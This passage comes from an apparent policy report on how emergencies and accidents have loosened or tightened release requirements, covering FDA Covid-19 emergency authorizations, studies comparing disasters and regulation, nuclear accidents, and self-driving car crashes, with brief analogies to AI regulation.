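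The change in liability had longer-lasting effects. According to *Products in a Pandemic*, the government's exposure to unlimited damages in 1976 led Congress to cap payments for injuries from childhood vaccines in 1986 and to drop the need to prove fault. In 2005, after heavy lobbying by drug companies, Congress passed the PREP Act, which protects manufacturers from almost all lawsuits over products used in a declared emergency. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021), in *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, explain that an injured person can sue only over "willful misconduct", and cite a report that the government's compensation fund had paid only 10% of claims. The 2005 law thus shifted much of the risk of a hurried vaccine from taxpayers, who took it on in 1976, to the people who take the vaccine.

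### The legal test for emergency use

By the time Covid-19 arrived, the FDA also had a standing power to allow products on less evidence. Congress created emergency use authorization in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. The immediate reason was a legal fight over the military's compulsory anthrax vaccinations. A court had halted them because the Pentagon was vaccinating soldiers without their consent to protect them against inhaled anthrax, a use the FDA hadn't properly approved. The first emergency authorization let the programme resume, but Congress had written the law broadly enough to cover civilians in an epidemic.

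FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out the legal conditions. They differ from those for full approval of a drug in four main ways:

| | Full approval | Emergency use authorization |
|---|---|---|
| When it is available | At any time | Only after the health secretary declares that an emergency or threat justifies it, for a serious disease with no adequate, approved and available alternative |
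| Effectiveness | "Substantial evidence" that the drug works | It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" |
| Safety | Adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks |
| How it ends | The FDA must go through a slower withdrawal process | The FDA can change or revoke it at any time, and it lapses when the declaration ends |

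The emergency standard is lower, but the FDA can still ask for more. The law permits, but does not require, the agency to authorise a product that meets the conditions, so officials can set very different requirements for different products in the same emergency. Parasidis and colleagues point out that this discretion also makes it easier for politicians to press for a particular decision. The FDA issued more than 400 emergency authorisations for Covid-19 products between February 2020 and early March 2021.

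### Antibody tests

At first, the emergency made it harder to introduce a new test for Covid-19. After the health secretary's declaration on February 4, 2020, laboratories needed authorization even for tests they had developed for their own use. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* notes that this slowed early testing. Meanwhile, most of the test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out didn't work. Of the 50 state and local health agencies that received them in early February, no more than eight could confirm that the kits worked.

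With the country short of tests, the FDA began on March 16 to let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without submitting their data first. A company had to check its own test and notify the agency. More than 175 antibody tests entered the market, according to *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021). Some came from companies that had previously sold scar creams or "male enhancement powder". The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that correctly cleared close to 20% of uninfected people, although the manufacturer had said they would clear 97%.

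Members of Congress first pushed for speed and then complained about the consequences. On March 31 a bipartisan group of 113 members urged the government to deploy antibody tests rapidly, warning of an "unnecessary economic tragedy" if people stayed at home because they couldn't prove they were immune. Nobody yet knew whether a positive result meant immunity. Nine days later, a House subcommittee wrote to the FDA about fraudulent tests and the lack of review.

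The FDA reversed the policy on May 4, after seven weeks. Companies then had to submit their data within ten days, and a test had to detect at least 90% of past infections and give a negative result to at least 95% of uninfected people. Even so, if 50 people in a group of 1,000 had been infected, a test that just met this standard would correctly identify 45 of them but give false positives to about 48 others. By spring 2021 the FDA had barred 240 of the unreviewed tests from distribution, but it had not recalled those already sold.

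Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later called the March policy "flawed", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. MedTech Dive reported that they partly blamed government officials for promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy. Shuren and Stenzel concluded that the FDA should authorise products before they go on sale, and proposed a way to evaluate them faster in the next emergency. A government that let AI companies approve their own models during a crisis would run a similar risk, because the least careful developers could release theirs first.

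### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 19, 2020, President Trump said that hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, could be a "game changer" against Covid-19. The FDA authorised it for certain hospital patients nine days later. Parasidis and colleagues describe the evidence as one randomised pilot study of 30 people, which found little or no effect, and one non-randomised study of 36 people. The FDA also knew the drug could disturb the heart's rhythm. The authorisation itself referred to "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data", as *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* notes.

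A government agency, not a drug company, had requested the authorization. Rick Bright, who ran the agency, later said in a whistleblower complaint that he had asked for it to head off a nationwide programme that leaders of the health department wanted, which would have made the drug much more widely available. If Bright's account is right, the emergency authorization was a compromise between full access and none.

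Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, because the FDA had approved it for other diseases. Prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000% in March 2020, mostly before the authorization. The FDA's decision mainly opened up supplies from the national stockpile and gave the drug official backing. Enthusiasm for the drug also diverted research. *Ethical, regulatory, and practical barriers to COVID-19 research* cites a June 2020 analysis that found planned enrolment in hydroxychloroquine trials was 237,000 people, or 35% of all participants in Covid-19 trials.

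The FDA warned about heart problems in April and revoked the authorization on June 15, eleven weeks after granting it, because a large randomised trial had found no benefit. White House adviser Peter Navarro kept pushing for the drug. An aide to Navarro drafted a new request and arranged for a Detroit hospital system to submit it, according to emails published in 2022 by the House's Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The FDA turned the request down in August 2020. By then the evidence against the drug was strong, whereas in March there had been little evidence either way.

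### Vaccines

In the summer of 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers that they should monitor the volunteers in their final trials for a median of two months after the last dose before asking for an emergency authorization, so that at least half would be observed for that long. Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, told the subcommittee that the agency had chosen this period after looking at when side effects of earlier vaccines had appeared. According to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020), the FDA also wanted trials to record at least five severe cases of Covid-19 among volunteers given a placebo, to help show whether a vaccine prevented serious illness.

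In September the FDA sent this guidance to the White House for approval. It would almost certainly push the first authorization past the presidential election on November 3. Hahn testified that the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, and others objected to the two-month requirement. Trump publicly called the guidance "a political move". The White House held it for about two weeks, although two officials told reporters that it had simply been under review.

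On October 6 the FDA got around the White House by putting the two-month standard in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers, who were due to meet later that month. Hahn told the White House but did not ask permission. Meadows approved the formal guidance the same day, and Trump called it "another political hit job", according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020).

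The evidence doesn't support the suspicion, noted in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020), that the FDA required two months of safety data to delay a vaccine until after the election. The FDA had told manufacturers about the standard months earlier, and the World Health Organization was proposing to ask for more data. The standard was still looser than the one for full approval, which the first vaccine received only in August 2021.

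Pfizer applied to the FDA on November 20. Britain authorized the vaccine on December 2, and Meadows summoned Hahn to his office that day. The FDA's advisers met on December 10, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency would authorize the vaccine. The next day Meadows reportedly told Hahn to resign if the authorization wasn't finished by nightfall, and the FDA issued it that day. The pressure can have saved only a day or so, because the FDA had already decided.

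### Why the FDA held firm on vaccines

The FDA gave in to pressure again in August 2020, after reversing its decisions on antibody tests and hydroxychloroquine, which weakens the explanation that it had learned from those mistakes. This time the product was convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who had recovered from Covid-19. The main study had no untreated group for comparison. The seven-day death rate was 8.7% among patients who got plasma within three days of diagnosis and 11.9% among those treated later. The leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised caution, while Trump accused the FDA of stalling to hurt him in the election. The FDA authorised plasma on August 23, the day before the Republican convention.

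At the press conference Hahn claimed that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients, roughly ten times the difference in the study. Scientists protested, and he apologised the next day. In March 2021 the NIH stopped a plasma trial because it had found no significant benefit. Experience and expert objections had not been enough to make the FDA wait. Several things were different when it stood firm on vaccines six weeks after the press conference.

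Public distrust was a bigger problem for a vaccine than for plasma. Doctors give plasma to sick people and generally consider it safe, but a vaccination campaign needs most healthy people to agree. In September only half of Americans told Gallup they would take a Covid-19 vaccine. Relaxing the standard might have produced a vaccine sooner but left fewer people willing to take it. Hahn told the subcommittee that he had resisted changes to the guidance because the press would report them and they would "further reduce vaccine confidence". He had reason to present himself as defending science, but he did publish the standard without permission. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* also described the guidance as an effort to restore confidence in the agency.

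The vaccine makers also had little interest in a lower standard, partly for commercial reasons, since they too needed the public to trust their products. In September, nine companies pledged not to seek authorization until a final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The White House could stop the FDA from publishing its guidance, but it couldn't make Pfizer apply early. By contrast, the government itself had requested the authorization for hydroxychloroquine. Dozens of small companies were racing to sell antibody tests, so a pledge by the careful ones wouldn't have stopped the rest.

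Waiting for the vaccine trials caused less delay than it seemed, because they were already running. Researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch Covid-19 before they could tell whether a vaccine worked. Pfizer announced its first results on November 9, eleven days before it applied for authorisation. It had earlier planned to look at the results after fewer infections, which might have given an answer in October, so the two-month standard may have delayed the application by somewhat more than eleven days. But in March, when the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, no large trial of the drug was close to producing results, and waiting for one would have taken months.

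Outside experts were much better organised by the autumn than in March, when the decision on hydroxychloroquine took nine days and left critics little time to respond. Seven former FDA commissioners, appointed by presidents of both parties, publicly accused the administration of undermining the agency. According to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines*, another group of experts urged Pfizer to wait until late November so that it would have two months of data. The FDA's planned meeting with its advisers also gave it a routine way to publish its standard.

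A single case can't show how much each of these factors mattered. But the NIH had also objected to plasma, without success, so the experts probably mattered less than the companies' pledge and the large trials that were about to show whether the vaccines worked. By late August more than seventy trials had evaluated plasma, but none had confirmed that it worked. It may also have helped that Hahn had just seen from the plasma affair how much another misjudgment could damage the agency.

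### Which loosenings lasted

The FDA usually reversed its decisions on particular products quickly when they went wrong. It reversed its decision on antibody tests after seven weeks and its decision on hydroxychloroquine after eleven. Changes to general rules lasted longer. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the FDA issued a rule that let the military give troops unapproved medical products without their consent. It revoked the rule only in 1999, after researchers suggested that two of the products might have contributed to veterans' illnesses. In August 2020, the health department ended the FDA's advance review of tests that laboratories develop for their own use. That change lasted until November 2021, under the next administration.

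The 1988 and 1992 approval routes, the 2004 emergency power and the 2005 liability shield are all still in force. None depended on one product, so the failure of a single drug or test didn't discredit them. Bioterrorism prompted the emergency power, but it now covers very different threats. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page lists an August 2025 declaration that covers products against New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals.

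In all these epidemics, people saw the product as a remedy. Deaths made the harm of waiting obvious in every case except 1976, when the feared deaths never came. Rivals mattered little, although Britain's earlier authorization added to the pressure on the FDA in December 2020. The FDA could already block unapproved drugs and vaccines, but by 2020 it also had an established procedure for authorizing them.

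## Studies that compare many crises

Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX crashes and thalidomide are famous partly because stricter rules followed them. Anyone looking for accidents that changed policy easily finds these cases and overlooks accidents that changed nothing. For example, Matejova's *Silver Linings* examines "some of the most impactful oil spills in recent history" to trace how spills can bring about reform. That is a sensible way to learn how spills lead to reform, but it can't show how often they do.

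A list of accidents compiled from memory can greatly overstate how often accidents lead to stricter rules. Suppose that 20 out of 100 accidents do. If people remember 16 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, two-thirds of the 24 accidents on their list led to stricter rules, compared with a true rate of one in five. A list of rushed approvals has a similar bias, because people remember the ones that went wrong. To avoid this bias, researchers have to choose their cases before looking at what followed, or at least include crises after which nothing changed.

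### Congress after five disasters

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tested whether five disasters made members of Congress more willing to vote for regulation. They were the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal, New York, in 1978, the Three Mile Island accident, the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Kahn used 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had selected. Fifteen of these votes came soon after one of the disasters and concerned a related measure. Kahn compared each representative's votes on these fifteen with their votes on other environmental measures in the same year.

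On average, representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side on disaster-related votes than on other votes. Kahn attributes this to committed environmentalists using the disasters to propose more ambitious measures. The sponsors of disaster-related measures took the environmentalist side in 73% of their own votes, compared with 57% for other sponsors. Among votes whose sponsors Kahn could identify, the gap between disaster-related and other votes was 3.3 points, and it fell to a statistically insignificant 0.7 points once he took the sponsor's record into account.

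The League, which chose the votes, mostly left out measures that nearly everyone supported. The House passed its oil-spill bill by 375 to 5 in November 1989, and after Three Mile Island it voted 350 to 10 for more money to train nuclear inspectors, but neither is among the fifteen votes. Kahn's result therefore shows how representatives voted on controversial proposals after a disaster, but it doesn't show that disasters fail to produce laws.

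Three of the fifteen proposals would have tightened release requirements for reactors, and the House rejected all three. In June 1979 it voted against blocking operating licences in states without an approved evacuation plan. That November it voted against a six-month halt to construction permits, and in 1987 it voted against holding the Seabrook and Shoreham plants to the NRC's older evacuation rules. But the NRC had paused licensing on its own authority in 1979 and soon required evacuation plans itself, so votes in Congress leave out most of the tightening that followed Three Mile Island.

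The five disasters also had very different effects. Representatives were 15 points more likely to take the environmentalist side on votes related to Love Canal, but 27 points less likely on votes related to Chernobyl. In 1975 and 1987, the House voted on whether to make nuclear companies pay the full cost of an accident. Of the 129 representatives who voted both times, 25 switched from support to opposition and five switched the other way. Two reactor accidents between the votes had not persuaded the House to impose this requirement, though much else had also changed in those twelve years.

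### Whether the disaster caused the law

Even when a law follows a disaster, the disaster may not be the main cause. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, Carpenter and Sin call the link between crises and new regulation a "commonplace assertion" among scholars. They complain that hardly anyone had tested the link because it was so widely believed.

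The 1938 law illustrates the difficulty. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history of the bill's five years in Congress, writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. Its supporters were fighting to keep the provisions they thought essential, which opponents were trying to remove. If Cavers is right, the sulfanilamide deaths affected the law's timing and content more than whether it passed. The deaths still mattered a great deal for release requirements, because the drug provisions were the part Congress reshaped after them.

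Carpenter later argued that the FDA and its allies in Congress, more than the disasters themselves, were the main force behind the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. According to a review in Asterisk of his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, Senator Kefauver's subcommittee leaked the thalidomide story to the *Washington Post* to help his struggling bill, and the FDA confirmed the details. There would have been no story to leak without thalidomide, but the same near miss might have produced a weaker law, or none, if the agency had been less respected or its allies less organised. CAISI, which has no power to block a model, would find it harder to play the FDA's role after an AI accident.

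### Different kinds of disaster

Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster*, which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, also found that organised experts mattered. Earthquakes prompted more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, largely because seismologists and engineers were already pressing for it, while hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates.

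The most detailed comparison of industrial and financial crises is the 2017 book *Policy Shock*, which has ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the final chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they studied crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to know how it happened. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant change. They also point out that Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a crisis. The book therefore can't be used to estimate how often a crisis leads to stricter rules, and its editors don't claim that it can.

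The project offers more on why some changes are substantial and others cosmetic. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a talk about the project, said that substantial change was more likely when the government had already worked on a reform that opponents had blocked. It was also more likely if the harm was severe, with clear victims and villains, and if people thought something similar could happen to them. This last condition may explain the votes after Chernobyl, since American officials could say that their reactors had a different design. Repeated crises add pressure and give experts time to improve their proposals. The process often takes a decade or more.

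"Regulatory change" can mean many things, however. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), another talk from the project, lists eight kinds of response to a crisis, only one of which is stricter standards. A government can also replace officials, collect more information, raise penalties, reorganise agencies or pay for research. A finding that regulation followed a crisis therefore doesn't show that products had to pass harder tests.

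*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoided the bias towards famous cases by studying 85 countries. Each government had rated its own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how far these scores changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, and compared the changes with the number and severity of floods, storms and other natural hazards in the first period. Countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve more and, if anything, improved slightly less. This held after the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and the type of hazard.

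Governments may not have rated themselves honestly, although the researchers checked the scores of two countries that reported large improvements. Severity was measured against each country's own past, so Australia counted as hard hit with 21 deaths. If reform often takes a decade, eight years of data would miss much of it. The bigger problem in applying the findings to AI is that no manufacturer can be blamed for a flood, and no regulator can prevent one by withholding a licence. The result is a reason not to assume that suffering leads to reform, but it is weaker evidence about what happens after a reactor accident or a plane crash.

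### Reactor building after accidents

In *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, Csereklyei (2014) studied nuclear power, which does have manufacturers and licences. She used yearly data from 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 to see whether accidents reduced the amount of reactor capacity that countries began building. The data covered the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Lucens, a small experimental reactor in Switzerland that had a meltdown in 1969. Only Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, and in some groups of countries its effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Countries that had already built reactors tended to keep building them, and rising energy use and worries about energy supply also encouraged construction.

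Csereklyei also found that Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States. That seems to conflict with Koomey and Hultman's evidence that American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident. But a fall in American construction starts after 1979 could have had other domestic causes, such as the utilities' surplus capacity. The worldwide results are also disputed. Csereklyei's 2013 working paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, notes that Fuhrmann had found a significant effect on construction from both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

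Construction is only a rough guide to release requirements, because a country can stop building reactors without changing its tests, or make its tests stricter and keep building. Announcements can also mislead, because governments don't always follow through. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum that led to a decision to give up nuclear power by 2010, but the government then let new plants load fuel, and Sweden still had reactors running in 2010. Nohrstedt's 2005 study found that the referendum would not have happened without the accident, but that the parties' short-term interests were the main reason for it.

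### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are the only accidents with the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events, but countries reacted to them very differently. After Chernobyl, a referendum led Italy to close all four of its nuclear plants. Finland dropped its plans for a new reactor and didn't start building one until 2005, while France and Japan kept building reactors.

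After Fukushima, Germany closed its oldest reactors within days and set a date for closing the rest. It already had a plan from 2000 to phase out nuclear power, which a later government had weakened months before the accident by extending the reactors' lives. Japan shut down all its reactors, replaced its nuclear regulator and made each plant meet stricter safety rules before restarting. China stopped approving new plants in March 2011, inspected the existing ones, and resumed approvals in October 2012 with higher safety standards. France kept its reactors running but ordered their owner to add emergency equipment that could survive an extreme earthquake or flood.

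Japan, China, Germany and France all became more restrictive after Fukushima, but only Japan and China clearly tightened the requirements a reactor had to meet before it could start. Germany abandoned nuclear power instead. Dependence on nuclear power explains part of the difference, since reactors supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity and less than a quarter of Germany's. China had few reactors but needed much more power, which made a long halt expensive.

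Governments reversed some of this after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas became scarce and expensive. Germany kept its last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months, until April 2023. In December 2022 Japan's government decided to restart more reactors and let some run for longer than sixty years. Japan's reactors still had to pass the post-Fukushima safety reviews before they could restart, so the energy crisis changed the country's nuclear plans more than its safety requirements.

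International responses also differed. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had negotiated two binding treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation. One requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other covers emergency help. Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan. The Soviet Union had said nothing about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, which exposed a gap in international law. The treaties had filled that gap by 2011, and most of the damage from Fukushima was inside Japan. Neither treaty required reactors to pass a new test before starting up, so even the stronger international response did little to tighten release requirements.

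### Two comparisons made with AI in mind

The contrast between the two treaties and the action plan comes from a blog post on whether an AI warning shot would lead to international agreements. The post also covers Three Mile Island, damage to the ozone layer and Covid-19. The cases were chosen because they are well documented, often come up in discussions of AI, and led to different amounts of cooperation. The post concludes that an agreement is more likely when a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready.

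The ozone case met nearly all of these conditions. Scientists had warned about the chemicals responsible since 1974, but governments agreed to limit them only in 1987, two years after the discovery of the hole over Antarctica. By then a UN agency had prepared the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Covid-19 fits less well. Countries still disagree about its origin, yet members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, after more than three years of talks and without the United States. A clear cause may therefore speed up an agreement without being essential.

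The paper improves on a list of successes by including cases with weak results. But four or five cases can't show which of five conditions matter most, and cases that AI researchers already discuss are likely to be famous ones. The paper calls its conditions a rough map. AI in 2026 would meet few of them, since no international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical expertise and acceptance by rival powers. That is reason to doubt that an AI accident would quickly produce a treaty, but a national government could still tighten its own requirements without one.

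AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve events from the history of nuclear power, fossil fuels, medical research and other fields. The group, which studies the long-term effects of AI, took some events from its own detailed case studies and is less confident about the others, whose sources it did not always read thoroughly. The list is also biased by its definition of warning signs as events followed by policies that remain important for decades. Even so, it records no clear policy result for two entries, extreme weather and the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory.

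The list is most useful for showing that policy responses can have little to do with the amount of harm. AI Impacts rates the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure, and the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, harmed nobody. Dolly and mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet opposition to these crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries in the late 1990s, and national bans led to an effective EU moratorium on new ones. Modified crops were also just reaching European shops, so Dolly and mad cow disease may have added to a backlash that would have happened anyway. Still, the case suggests that an alarming event in one field could tighten requirements for an unrelated product, so a harmless AI system might face tighter requirements because of an event it had no part in.

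Three other entries concern experiments on people who had not properly consented. In one of them, the Tuskegee study, doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Its exposure in 1972 helped lead to a 1974 law that requires American institutions with federal funding to have a board review research on people before it starts. This requirement has lasted, and it applies to a whole field rather than to one product.

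### Why outside emergencies are missing

These comparisons suggest that when an accident leads governments to change release requirements, they usually tighten them, but many accidents lead to no change. No one has worked out how likely an accident is to change the requirements, because the broad studies measured votes, construction or disaster planning, and the studies that looked closely at rules mostly chose crises that had changed them.

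Studies that compare many crises reveal much less about outside emergencies than about accidents. Most track whether new regulation follows an accident, so a waived test would count as no change or not appear at all. Loosening is also easy to miss because it can happen without a new law. The FDA needed none to let unreviewed antibody tests onto the market in 2020, so a count of statutes would have missed the change.

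A fairer test would begin with a list of declared emergencies and record every product awaiting approval when each began, whether or not officials sped up its review. A list of the FDA's Covid-19 authorisations would not be enough, because it would leave out the applications the agency refused or left waiting.

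## Self-driving car accidents and permits

Self-driving cars are the closest AI equivalent to reactors, aircraft and drugs, because they have a record of accidents and some states require permits for them that officials can revoke. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (use by the public). Arizona relied on an executive order from its governor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, sets standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency usually acts only after a problem appears. No federal standard covers how well a car's software drives.

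### A death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She is believed to be the first person killed by an autonomous vehicle, according to *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (Pullen, 2018). The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking down at a video on a phone.

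Uber immediately stopped its tests in every city. Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey indefinitely suspended the company's permission to test in Arizona. As Korosec notes in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* (2018), Ducey had favoured light regulation as a way to attract technology companies. But video of the crash was now public, and he called it "disturbing and alarming" in a letter quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars* (2018). In May Uber closed its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers.

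The suspension applied only to Uber. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, kept driving in the Phoenix suburbs and began selling rides there that December. Ducey had updated his executive order less than three weeks before the crash to allow cars with nobody inside, and he left it in force. Two weeks after the crash, California began accepting applications for tests without a safety driver, as planned.

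The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, concluded in November 2019 that an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber had contributed to the crash. It also called for a federal review of test vehicles before they use public roads, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says ‘Inadequate Safety Culture’ Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash* (2019). NHTSA has not created such a review. The proposal came 20 months after Herzberg's death, when most public attention had gone. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window had probably closed before the proposal was ready.

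### Cruise and the missing video

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured.

Cruise met officials the next day. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the company showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a safety driver.

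Cruise denied hiding anything. A law firm it later hired concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Intentional or not, the omission was a large part of the case against the company. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds for the suspension. Two concerned the danger from the vehicles, and the other two were that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that an "act or omission" had put the public at unreasonable risk. In its order, the DMV applied this last ground to Cruise's silence about the dragging.

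It is hard to tell how much the injury and the concealment each contributed to the suspension, because the part of the video that officials didn't see also showed the worst part of the accident. The DMV might have suspended Cruise for the dragging alone, since it thought this showed that the cars might not respond safely to an injured pedestrian. But if a regulator relies on a company's account of an accident and stops trusting that account, it has little reason to accept the company's promise of a fix.

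Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the accident wasn't the only cause, but Cruise had lost a year in which Waymo expanded. Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one, but neither federal penalty was for the injury itself.

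Waymo again kept its permits. San Francisco had earlier asked California's Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over robotaxis with the DMV, to set safety requirements before letting the companies expand. On the day of the suspension, City Attorney David Chiu repeated a call for the commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The commission did not, and in March 2024 it allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles. California did pass a law that year that lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law took effect in July 2026 and deals with cars already on the road.

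### Federal reporting and exemptions

NHTSA could penalize Cruise for incomplete reports because of an order it had issued in June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death. The order required companies to report crashes involving self-driving or advanced driver-assistance systems, the serious ones within one day. This let the agency see patterns across companies and catch incomplete accounts like Cruise's, but the order didn't require cars to pass a new test before going on the road.

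In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a new framework for automated vehicles. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "we're in a race with China to out-innovate," according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025). He also argued that crash reporting cost developers too much and that the country needed one national standard instead of fifty. NHTSA kept its crash reporting order but eased it from June 2025, giving companies five days to report a serious crash and no longer requiring them to report some less serious ones.

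Under the framework, NHTSA also extended a fast programme for exemptions from vehicle standards, previously open only to imported cars, to cars built in the United States. The Washington Times (2025) described the programme as covering vehicles for research or other non-commercial use. Companies that want to sell exempt cars need a different exemption, which is limited to 2,500 cars a year. The department promised faster decisions on those exemptions too, though the law firm Sidley, in *Department of Transportation Announces a Streamlined Regulatory Exemption Process for Autonomous Vehicles*, expected that applying would still take substantial work.

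These changes loosened federal requirements only modestly. An exemption can let a company leave out a steering wheel or a mirror, but there is no federal test of the car's driving to waive. No emergency prompted the changes. The administration cited rivalry with China to support them, but it also wanted them for other reasons, including lower costs for manufacturers.

### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

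Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused them because its cars had been driving into construction zones, and in June it filed a federal recall, reporting more than a dozen such incidents. For a self-driving car, a recall usually means a software update. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety." *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo said nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and there was no collision.

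The DMV did not restrict Waymo's service on other streets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company must prove its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. This is a new release requirement, but it applies only to Waymo. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Within days, it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over problems handling closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

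The DMV had a good reason not to accept another software update by itself, since the earlier corrections hadn't stopped the problem. Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses may have failed too. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the date Waymo gave for finishing the installation of the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The FAA's directive after the first 737 MAX crash also failed to prevent a second crash.

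In September 2026, NHTSA began reviewing how Tesla had certified its Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without the usual human controls (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*). By October, the agency was also investigating whether Tesla's driverless taxis broke speed limits near schools (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones*). Such investigations can lead to a recall, but opening one doesn't take a car off the road.

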